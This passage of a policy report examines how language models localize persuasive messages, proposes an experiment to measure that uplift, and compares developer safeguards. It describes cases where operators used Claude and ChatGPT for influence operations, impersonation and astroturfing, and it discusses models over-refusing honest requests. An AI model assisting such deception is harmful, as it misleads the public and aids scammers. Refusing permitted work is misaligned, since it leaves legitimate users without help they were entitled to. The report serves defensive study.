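According to the review, such methods are poorly tested in African languages. The sycophancy study suggests that coverage matters. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, and Gemma 3 were about as sycophantic in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But in languages their training had missed, such as Khmer, Sarvam-M's rate rose from about 20% to 57%. Shah and colleagues attribute much of this to how efficiently a model splits a language's words into pieces. Their evidence is a correlation,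 and models that split words well have usually also seen more of the language.

Where native examples are scarce, translating a text into English and then classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. Translation takes few resources, but it can lose local meaning needed to classify the text correctly.

Some attempts to make multilingual models safer have backfired. When researchers trained models to copy another model's refusals, attacks became up to 16.6 percentage points more successful because some of the example refusals were ambiguous. Removing those examples reduced the damage. Another team found that training a model on a new language could weaken its safeguards even when all the training text was harmless. A charity that adapts an open-weight model to write better Twi could therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

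Stricter safeguards can also block honest users. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests in Twi are harmful. A new filter that catches nine of them but wrongly blocks 5% of the honest ones would stop about 50 honest requests. A clinic that wants a leaflet about a poisonous product has to name the poison, and a bank that warns customers about a scam has to describe it. The gains in the review are mostly in blocking harm, so they don't show how honest users were affected. The institutes' test of agents is better at measuring this because it counts refusing a harmless task as a failure.

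Local reviewers can catch both kinds of mistake if there are enough of them. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, supported by the mobile phone industry association GSMA, drew more than 42,000 attempted attacks from 320 participants. The organizers kept 4,216 as reproducible tests, covering African languages and prompts that mix languages, as many Africans do in everyday speech.

Reviewers also need the means to run such tests themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who did what in the three joint exercises the institutes have published. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling answers to writing tasks, but the researchers found no record of it running any of the models. Singapore and Britain led the exercise on agents and its main testing. When a developer releases a new model, Kenya's experts may know which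 Swahili messages to test but still depend on another country's institute, or the developer, to run the test.

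## How to measure what localization adds

In Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini as the persuader in live chats. They state that they did not assess how much a model helps someone who uses it to write deceptive content for a campaign. Most of the propagandists in OpenAI's cases used ChatGPT to write such content, so a test of localization has to compare finished texts that make the same argument in the same language. The design below is a hypothetical example of such a test.

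### Four versions of one message

Suppose researchers start with twenty short, accurate, harmless American messages, such as reasons to give blood or install a smoke alarm. They prepare four versions of each message for readers in Poland.

| Version | Who or what writes it | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | A translator who writes correct Polish but keeps every reference | The baseline for localization |
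| Ordinary machine translation | A standard translation tool, with no editing | What an operator could already get |
| Model localization | A language model told to adapt the message for Polish readers | The ability under test |
| Native-speaker writing | A Polish copywriter who has the same facts | What skilled human work achieves |

The literal version has to be grammatical, or the comparison would mix the benefit of localization with the harm done by mistakes. Machine translation is tested as a separate version because it may contain mistakes and may localize the text without instructions to do so, as GPT-4.5's plain translations into Japanese did.

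If researchers test only one message, the localized version might win because it has a better opening line. Testing twenty messages makes such luck less important. The researchers should also use the same list of facts in every version. Replacing an American hospital with a Polish one is localization, but adding a new statistic may make the message more convincing because it contains more evidence.

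*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) suggests a way to separate the effect of phrasing from that of references. The researchers asked native speakers to choose the moral that best fitted a story. They first translated every moral through another language, to reduce the advantage of morals written in the reader's own language. A localization test could do the same to half of the localized texts. A reference to a Polish hospital would survive this translation, but much of the Polish phrasing would not. The difference between the two halves would therefore indicate how much the phrasing contributed.

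The researchers also need to choose the model's instructions in advance. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared four ways of prompting models for advice in 12 languages and found that the prompts' effects on style varied substantially between models, so a result for one model and prompt may not hold for another. Operators also revise their drafts, so a test that uses only the model's first draft could underestimate what they would achieve.

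### Cost, foreignness and attitude

**Cost per usable message** is the total cost of all drafts divided by the number that pass review by native speakers who don't know which version they are reading. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators checked 400 AI-written English texts, and both annotators accepted about 88%. At that rate, if each draft cost $1 in fees and checking, a usable one would cost about $1.13.

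Refusals also matter to the measurement because, although they add almost nothing in fees, the operator has to reword the request or switch models. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked models for political arguments aimed at women or at men. GPT-5 refused 77% of the requests, while several other models refused none.

A separate group of readers should judge **foreign authorship**, because asking whether a foreigner wrote a text makes people suspicious of it. They would read a mix of the four versions and guess which texts came from abroad. The share of native-speaker texts they call foreign is their false-alarm rate. If they call 60% of the literal translations foreign, 30% of the localized texts and 25% of the native ones, localization has removed most of the clues. It would also be useful to test some fact-checkers,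 who may notice more than ordinary readers do.

**Attitude change** can use the 0 to 100 scale from the DeepMind study, before and after reading. A control group would read something unrelated. Localization uplift is then the localized version's effect minus the literal version's effect:

uplift = (localized − control) − (literal − control) = localized − literal

Suppose the control group averages 50 points afterwards, readers of the literal version 54 and readers of the localized version 56. The uplift is 2 points, or 0.10 standard deviations if people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. The control group's average cancels out of the formula, but researchers need it to see that localization increased the message's effect by half, from 4 points to 6.

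An operator who already has a translation tool gains less than this if machine translation alone produces part of the effect. If readers of the machine translation averaged 55.5, the model would add only half a point to what the operator could already achieve.

Researchers could test whether localization also makes people more likely to read a message by placing the messages in a mock news feed and recording who stops to read them.

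### How many readers it takes

The standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size is:

n per group = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With these values, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7, so n is roughly 15.7/d².

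| Difference, in standard deviations | People per group | Four groups, one language | Four groups, 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | 480 | 7,700 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 6,280 | 100,500 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 25,120 | 402,000 |

The first row matches the whole effect of one open conversation with an AI about basic income, and localization would probably add much less. Cultural tailoring of cancer messages had an average benefit of *r* = .12, or about 0.24 standard deviations, which would take about 270 people per group to detect. For printed health materials tailored to their readers, the average was closer to 0.15, which would take about 700. The DeepMind study had about 370 people in each group of each experiment, which on a scale like this one is enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 but not one of 0.10.

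Asking for people's opinions beforehand can reduce the number of participants needed. If earlier answers explain 79% of the variation in later ones, roughly as in the Polish election experiment, researchers need only 21% as many people, or about 330 per group instead of 1,570. People may have weaker opinions about smoke alarms, which would make the saving smaller.

### Testing many languages

A test in 16 languages that could detect an uplift of 0.10 in each would need about 100,000 people, more than took part in the largest British study of AI persuasion. Dropping the machine-translated and native-speaker versions would halve that number, but the researchers would no longer know whether the model beats existing tools.

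Running many tests and comparing languages both require larger groups. If localization had no effect anywhere, 16 separate tests at the 5% level would have a 56% chance of producing at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% threshold by 16 corrects for this, but raises the requirement from 1,570 people per group to about 2,880. To detect that the uplift in Twi is 0.10 larger than in German, the researchers would need about 3,140 people per group in each language, because both uplifts are uncertain.

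They could instead recruit about 100 people per group in each language and estimate the average uplift across all 16. That is affordable, but the average could hide a large effect in one language. In 22 of 24 comparisons in the DeepMind study, Indian participants' outcomes differed significantly from those of British or American participants. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also calls for larger samples from outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. A sensible compromise would be to run a small test in every language, then a full one where the early results or recent campaigns are concerning.

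### Benchmarks that examine only the text

Software can score thousands of texts for what it costs to pay a few participants. Modzelewski and colleagues built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. They started with persuasive texts written by people, including news articles and, in English, diplomats' posts on X and arguments on Reddit. Four models paraphrased each text, made its persuasion subtler, made it stronger, or wrote a new text from a one-sentence summary. The researchers then had the same four models label texts as persuasive or not.

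They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of persuasive texts a detector catches with the share of flagged texts that are persuasive. A perfect score is 1. In English, subtle rewriting cut the score by about 20% on average, while texts written from a summary were about 10% easier to detect. The pattern was the same in the other five languages, but the size of the differences depended heavily on the detector. In Polish, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.73 for human texts to 0.46 for subtle rewrites, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell only from 0.77 to 0.70.

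These scores can make a weak detector look better than it is. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that labelled everything persuasive would score 0.67. None of the four detectors clearly beat that on the human-written Reddit arguments.

The Persuaficial collection cannot measure what localization adds, because its Polish texts are rewrites of Polish news rather than adaptations of foreign messages. The detectors also look for persuasion, not foreign authorship, and nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds. Researchers could add literal and localized versions of foreign messages to test whether localization helps propaganda get past a platform's filters.

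Pauli and colleagues studied style in 16 languages. They kept their requests in English and told GPT-5 mini which language to answer in. Each of the 150 requests, such as asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, had a version with a female recipient and a version with a male one. GPT-4o compared the two answers on 19 features, including emotional appeal, directness and politeness. Messages to women tended to be warmer and messages to men more direct, and this pattern was broadly similar across languages.

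The researchers compared messages across languages only for English, Japanese and German. GPT-4o rated the Japanese and German messages as more formal and polite, and the English ones higher on most other features. These ratings are weak evidence of how persuasive the messages are, since Japanese readers may find that level of formality ordinary.

GPT-4o's scoring was also less consistent for some languages than for others. When the researchers translated the answers into English and scored them again, the measured gap between messages to women and messages to men usually changed by 2% to 14%, but for Vietnamese it changed by 52%. They also warn that their categories come mainly from Western theory and may miss strategies that matter elsewhere.

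Still, judging 150 pairs of messages cost less than $1.30, so the method is a good check before an expensive experiment. If neither the software nor a native speaker can find much difference between the literal and localized versions, there is little point in recruiting thousands of people to compare them.

### Simulated audiences

Researchers can also replace the readers with language models that play people from the target audience. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a reasonable case for this. GPT-4o repeated three experiments on foreign-policy judgment in the roles of real survey participants. The simulated individuals reproduced the direction of the human result in all three, and simulated groups did so in five of six comparisons. The simulations could get the size of an effect wrong, so Zhu and colleagues recommend using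 them to choose what to test on people. Such errors make simulation less useful for measuring localization, where researchers mainly need to know the size of the effect.

Models are also poor at predicting which text will persuade someone. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on replies from a Reddit forum whose members mark the ones that changed their minds. The models misjudged between 41% and 46% of the replies. Half of the replies had changed someone's mind, so random guessing would misjudge 50%. Compared with people, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A localized message may differ from a literal translation in these same respects. The test was only in English, and the models may do worse in other languages.

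Changing the language of a message can also change how receptive a simulated reader is. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both a fundraiser for Save the Children and the person it was trying to persuade. The most successful version of the fundraiser won a donation in 250 of 300 conversations in Japanese and 181 of 300 in English, with the same set of personas. The gap may not come from the fundraiser's messages, because the simulated donors switched language too, and Nozue and colleagues suggest that they were more receptive in Japanese. The researchers call experiments with real people essential.

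Even a modest shift of this kind could exceed the uplift. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) put the same questions to the same simulated people in Lithuanian and English, and their answers differed by an average of 0.26 points per question. If human answers to such questions have a standard deviation of about one point, that difference is about 0.26 standard deviations, more than twice an uplift of 0.10.

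In *Measuring the Symbolic Power of Languages with LLM-based Multilingual Persuasion Simulation*, Huang and Cheng (2026) had GPT-4o play pairs of people from multilingual countries. English was the most persuasive language in most areas of Indian life, and French led in much of Moroccan life, which fits earlier research on prestige. Tamil and Telugu did badly in every area, although research with people finds that both have strong regional prestige. The simulation also favoured English for health and safety, where governments mostly use official or national languages. A health ministry that relied on the simulation might drop a Tamil leaflet that Tamil speakers would have preferred.

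Prompting in the local language is an obvious but unreliable remedy. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested it in 16 societies and found that local-language prompts sometimes made the models' answers differ more between societies, but not consistently in the right direction. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) covers 28 countries but used only English prompts, and proposes prompting in the questionnaire's language as the next test. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) draws its main conclusion, stated in the title, from European survey data. A simulated audience built on such assumptions might rate a localized message highly for matching a stereotype that would irritate real readers.

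Simulation can therefore help researchers discard weak drafts, but they need human participants to estimate uplift. Zhu and colleagues found that adding simulated answers to a human sample that overrepresented certain groups sometimes improved the estimate, once they had used human answers to correct the model's bias. An improvement that occurs only sometimes is a weak basis for planning a budget, and researchers working in Twi would still have to recruit some Twi speakers to make the correction.

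### Ethical limits

An experiment of this kind could harm its participants, and its results could teach propagandists and scammers what works. Researchers can avoid much of the risk to participants by using accurate messages on harmless subjects, such as fitting a smoke alarm, because people persuaded by them would not be harmed.

Akbulut and colleagues used more deception than a localization test needs. They invented an organization and let participants believe that it was real and that they were giving it part of their bonus. A review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and participants afterwards had to watch an explanation and pass a quiz on it. Researchers testing localization could truthfully tell participants at the start that the texts come from several kinds of author, then reveal at the end who or what wrote theirs. The test would still need an ethics review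 that included people from the participants' country, who are more likely to notice when a seemingly harmless subject is sensitive there.

To limit how much the study helps propagandists and scammers, the researchers could publish their method and the size of the uplift, but share the most effective prompts and texts only with other researchers who apply.

These limits make the results less informative about real abuse. Readers have little reason to resist advice about smoke alarms, but many would resist propaganda against their own party. The experiment would also leave out false identities and requests for money, so even if it showed that localization makes text more convincing, it could not measure how much a scammer would gain from that.

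### What result should trigger action

Researchers should decide what result would be worrying before they collect data, or they will be tempted to fit the threshold to the finding. An uplift of 0.10 is a defensible threshold. If 20 in 100 readers of a literal translation came to agree with its message, about 23 in 100 readers of the localized version would. That difference is one or two additional people for a propaganda post with 57 views and more than 4,000 for a post with 150,000 views.

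With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error on the uplift is about 0.07 either way, before any adjustment for earlier opinions:

- **An estimate of 0.18** would put the plausible range at 0.11 to 0.25. If the result held up with new messages, and the model also clearly beat ordinary machine translation, developers would have good reason to add safeguards against deceptive uses.
- **An estimate of zero** would rule out an uplift of 0.10 for these messages and readers, and with it most of the case for restricting localization because it persuades.
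- **An estimate of 0.05** would leave a range of −0.02 to 0.12. The right response is to recruit more people, not to announce that localization is safe.

The other two measurements would justify different responses. If native readers can recognize machine translation as foreign but not the model's text, banks and platforms should stop treating odd wording as a warning sign, even if the uplift is zero. If only the cost per message falls, platforms should prepare for more messages and look for the accounts that post them.

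A large uplift would help a blood bank recruit Polish donors, so it is not by itself a reason to stop models from adapting messages. The researchers should also test whether operators could get the same help elsewhere by producing the localized version twice, once with the developer's newest model and once with the best open-weight model. If readers respond equally to both versions, restricting the newest model would do little to stop an operator who can download the open-weight model.

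## How developers and regulators restrict harmful use

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all let customers adapt a message to another culture, but their usage policies restrict what customers may do with the result. Asking for a fake bank message breaks these policies, however weak the model is. The companies also have safety frameworks, which commit them to taking precautions only if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm.

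### What customers may not do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake personas and fake news outlets that mislead people about who is speaking or how many people share a view. It also bans hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence the public. Other clauses cover phishing, scams and false professional credentials. The policy does not mention translation or localization, but its rules against deception apply in any language. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas.

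As of November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban fraud, scams and impersonation, but also political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Read literally, the ban on campaigning covers even honest material, such as a leaflet in natural Vietnamese that a council candidate in California wants for her own voters. Anthropic also had blanket limits on political content, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) eased them because they had hindered legitimate work.

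A rule against deception suits localized content better than a rule against political content. In the "Fish Food" operation, for example, Rybar's own accounts and the undeclared ones may have used equally good Spanish, but only the undeclared ones hid the source. A ban on culturally adapted persuasion would have covered both, as well as the Vietnamese leaflet.

### When a model counts as too manipulative

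The companies' safety frameworks differ more than their usage policies do.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold for manipulation | None | One, which Google calls exploratory | None in its main safety policy |
| Usual trigger for action | Misuse found after release | Test results close to the threshold | A suspected breach of the usage policy |
| Mention of language or culture | None in its passages on manipulation | None in the threshold | None in the usage policy's rules on deception |

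OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its plan for severe risks. In the beta version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, kept only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI left persuasion to its guidelines for model behaviour, its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer assess before release whether a model could persuade or manipulate people.

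OpenAI did not explain which criterion persuasion did not meet. Speed seems the most likely, since a propaganda campaign usually takes months and somebody may expose it during that time. That reasoning is weaker for fraud, where a victim can lose her savings in an afternoon and never get them back.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought manipulation back under another name, listing "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation, so no level of persuasive skill would automatically trigger precautions. It argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing before release.

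OpenAI's argument is reasonable about concealment, because no test before release can predict that a customer will put a false name under a well-localized text. But monitoring can't show whether the text is more persuasive than the previous model's, because OpenAI sees the prompts but not how readers respond. That requires an experiment with readers, such as the comparison of four versions proposed above.

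The framework's definition of severe harm also fits fraud badly. Its examples are more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Investment and romance fraud in Japan cost more than $1 billion in 2025, but the losses came from many gangs defrauding many victims.

Google's approach is closer to the one OpenAI abandoned. The 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could use it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this would probably cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold. When a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If the model reaches the critical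 level, Google prepares a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), which an internal body must approve before general release. Possible safeguards include further safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks.

The threshold covers only part of the problem. It tracks models that could change people's minds "in direct human-AI interactions", according to King (2026) in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. That would include a chatbot that flirts with victims of a dating scam, but apparently not a model that writes posts for an operator to publish. Some propagandists do use models for conversation, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one operation linked to an Iranian opposition group had the company's model Claude imitate a real activist and hold political conversations with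 his contacts.

King also acknowledges that the effects of manipulation vary "heavily by topic, culture and context". In Google DeepMind's nine studies, the model was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. The same may be true of languages, so it is a weakness for a testing threshold not to mention them. It makes sense for a usage policy to ignore language, because a false identity is equally deceptive in all of them.

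An outside reviewer could ask which languages the tests covered. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organization GovAI, criticizes Google for relying on internal judgement and not specifying when it would involve outside experts or what it would show them.

Anthropic's main safety policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under a separate compliance framework, but in practice it relies mostly on enforcing its usage policy. If it suspects a breach, it can warn the customer or slow, limit or close the account.

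### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Scammers who already ignore fraud laws are unlikely to obey this ban, so the Act's rules for developers matter more here. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

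The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to restrict harmful use. It is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* notes, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, add safeguards and assess it again.

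Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these obligations on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code seems to have influenced OpenAI. The company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared. It later addressed manipulation again in a document that it says explains how its practices align with the Code and a Californian law. The Preparedness Framework, which still guides OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, does not track persuasion. Legal pressure may therefore have changed what OpenAI documents more than what it tests. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, would have to judge whether a framework without a capability tier for manipulation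 is adequate.

### Why a single request reveals so little

Anthropic describes a user who worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic and was trying to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated incoming replies and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked the dialect and military vocabulary. Anthropic thought the user was aligned with the Chinese government, and perhaps a contractor for state security. Claude declined several other requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas.

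An aid agency that interviews displaced families in Syria needs much the same translation. Both requests fall in the "gray zone" of prompts whose meaning depends on context. OpenAI says a "meaningful share" of the malicious activity it sees falls in this zone.

A model that judges each request separately will help the recruiter if it accepts every plausible translation, and will fail the aid agency if it refuses whatever a recruiter might ask for. It may also refuse requests that look worse than they are, such as one from a bank in Kumasi that wants a convincing fake text message in Twi to train its staff.

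The topic of a request is also a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A marketer in Kenya had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets that praised a minister and were meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The marketer used the same template for shops, and disguised at least one of those promotions as ordinary users' tweets. A filter for political content would have let through that promotion, which deceived readers in the same way.

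Context is much more informative than a single request. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to rewrite news for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. An honest editor in Kinshasa might ask for one of those articles. But on 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, each in a tone adjusted to its region. An investigator who compared the sites could detect the common source despite the localization, though someone who read only one site might not.

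### Five controls and their costs

Developers can restrict harmful use by acting on individual requests, accounts, customers' identities or model releases, or by sharing information with other companies. Each of these options gives them different information.

| Control | What it can see | What it misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The wording of a request | Who is asking, and why | Legitimate work blocked |
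| Account investigation | Many requests together, sometimes with plans and reports | Work done with other tools, and most of what follows publication | Less privacy, and wrongful bans |
| Customer checks for bulk use | Who answers for a large account | Small operations, and real firms that deceive | Paperwork, which is hardest for people without documents |
| Staged release | What a new model can do, and how its first users behave | Abuse for which older models are good enough | A longer wait for better models |
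| Sharing evidence with platforms | Links between prompts and live accounts | Broadcasters and websites outside the platforms' control | One mistake can cost someone several accounts |

Refusals take little effort, work immediately, and can prevent the worst part of a project. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station. Claude wrote much of it but refused the operator's request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke security forces into acting against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected the people who would have been named, though it did not stop the propaganda.

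Refusals work best when the malice is obvious. Claude turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the individual tasks looked harmless, as most localization does. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi only because the user had described it. Refusals may also be less reliable in languages such as Hausa.

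Investigators who can read an account's history often find that the user has stated their purpose. A user in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced false stories in Bengali told Claude to simplify them "so even village people understand", and wrote elsewhere that "no one knows the news is fake". The request to simplify is ordinary localization, which a health ministry might want for a vaccination leaflet, but the remark about fake news would be hard to explain innocently.

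Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection and investigations, and outside tips led to the other two. Anthropic can sometimes catch an operation before anything appears online, whereas a social media company usually sees the finished posts. After publication, the social media company has the better view, and Anthropic depends on public sources and other companies' data to learn whether anybody read the posts. Because Anthropic reports only the operations it found, nobody can calculate from its cases what share it misses.

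To restrict harmful use, developers have to examine conversations that customers may consider private, and they sometimes ban the wrong people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many accounts were banned for propaganda or scams, or how many belonged to honest translators.

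LKM was a working advertising agency, so it could probably have proved its identity if bulk customers had been checked. The Turkish company that Anthropic linked to about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia was also a real business. Identity checks would have made it easier to hold these firms responsible and keep them out afterwards, but not to recognize them at the start. A check triggered by volume would miss other operators, such as the one in Bangladesh, which generated at least 1,500 headlines but used 29 accounts, or about 50 headlines per account.

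Such checks could spare small users if the limit were high enough. A clinic that adapts ten leaflets a year would never reach the limit, while a translation agency would have to fill in a form. Anthropic already runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, where approved customers get adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for persuasion would be harder to design. A laboratory can show what it studies, but a public relations firm can prove that some of its clients are honest without showing that they all are.

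Staged release means giving a new model to a few testers or approved customers before everyone else. It is most useful when the new model can do something dangerous that older ones cannot. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, filters stopped its stronger models from helping a researcher plan bird flu experiments, and Anthropic estimated that its weaker models gave mainly clerical help. A propagandist loses much less by using an older model, since it may already write natural Spanish. None of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported used its most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos, so holding those models back would not have prevented any of them.

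The case for staged release would be stronger if a new model were fluent in a language that earlier models wrote badly, such as Twi. A delay of a few weeks would give local reviewers time to check whether the model refuses harmful requests in Twi. It would also make Twi speakers wait for the first model that worked well in their language, while English speakers would lose little by using the old one in the meantime.

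Sharing evidence partly makes up for what each company cannot see. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned Kenyan operation that had resumed on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found related activity on its own platform. In the Central African case, the tip came from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic also published a technical identifier that links LKM's sites to a single account, so that other companies can act against them.

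Platforms can use such evidence to remove fake accounts, but they cannot take a radio station off the air. The station in the Central African Republic broadcast the Russian operator's material daily on FM. Across its cases, Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it. Sharing evidence also makes errors more harmful. If several companies act on one mistaken report, a legitimate marketing agency could lose both its AI tools and its social media accounts, and struggle to find out who first accused it.

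### Models that anyone can download

An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can avoid most of these controls. The developer can't see his prompts or close his account, and he can retrain the model to refuse less. In *AI Propaganda Factories with Language Models* (2025), Lukasz Olejnik had small models that run on ordinary hardware write political messages as assigned personas. He found that the persona affected the output more than the choice of model did. If operators can easily switch models, blocking access to any one of them achieves little. Olejnik therefore recommends detecting suspicious conversations and disrupting the infrastructure that coordinates campaigns. Investigators may be able to recognize automated personas by the same consistency that makes them useful to propagandists.

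His experiments support part of this conclusion. They show that small models can stay in character, as scored by software rather than human raters, but not that the messages persuaded anyone or that a reader in Accra or Osaka would have taken the writer for a local.

Google partly concedes the objection in its framework, writing that its precautions will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. It also considers the added risk of releasing a model low if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. That is sensible for one company deciding about one model, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

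The objection is also a problem for OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release. OpenAI has published open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and it cannot monitor the people who download them. Testing before release is the developer's last chance to prevent harm from such models. That is a good reason to have a threshold for manipulation, even if monitoring works well for ChatGPT.

Still, operators act as if commercial models are worth having. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, yet people at three Iranian propaganda institutions went to some trouble to open accounts when they could have downloaded a model. Perhaps Claude wrote better Urdu and Malay, or perhaps they didn't want to run their own system. Either way, losing the accounts was a setback, though it may have been a small one, because banned users often return. "Stop News" resumed after OpenAI exposed it, and a group that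 resold access to biologists was using Anthropic's models again within days of a ban. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time or money operators lose to a ban.

A clearer benefit of hosting a model is that the developer can find and expose misuse. The Iranian users repeatedly told Claude about their institutions and roles. Another operator, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, gave Claude a planning document that named senior officials as its intended readers. OpenAI learned from a user's status report that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead. If the operators had used a downloaded model, this information would have stayed on their own computers.

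Developers have a reason not to refuse too early, because someone turned away at the first doubtful translation may switch to an open-weight model before anybody identifies him. But a developer that lets him continue while it investigates is helping him in the meantime. Observing a propaganda network with almost no readers for a few weeks does little harm and may reveal who is paying for it. When a scammer is talking to a victim, however, even a day's delay could cost the victim a lot of money.

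Olejnik's recommendation therefore fits much of what developers already do. Reading the history of a suspicious account is a form of detection, and a company that hosts a model can do it earlier than anyone else. His objection applies mainly to blanket refusals and to withholding models for fear of localization, since these restrict honest users while a determined operator can use another model. The objection is weaker for languages that small open-weight models still write badly. An operator who wants good Twi may need a commercial model, so closing his account could delay him. A village clinic may need the same model, and it can still use it after the developer bans someone else for posing as a bank.
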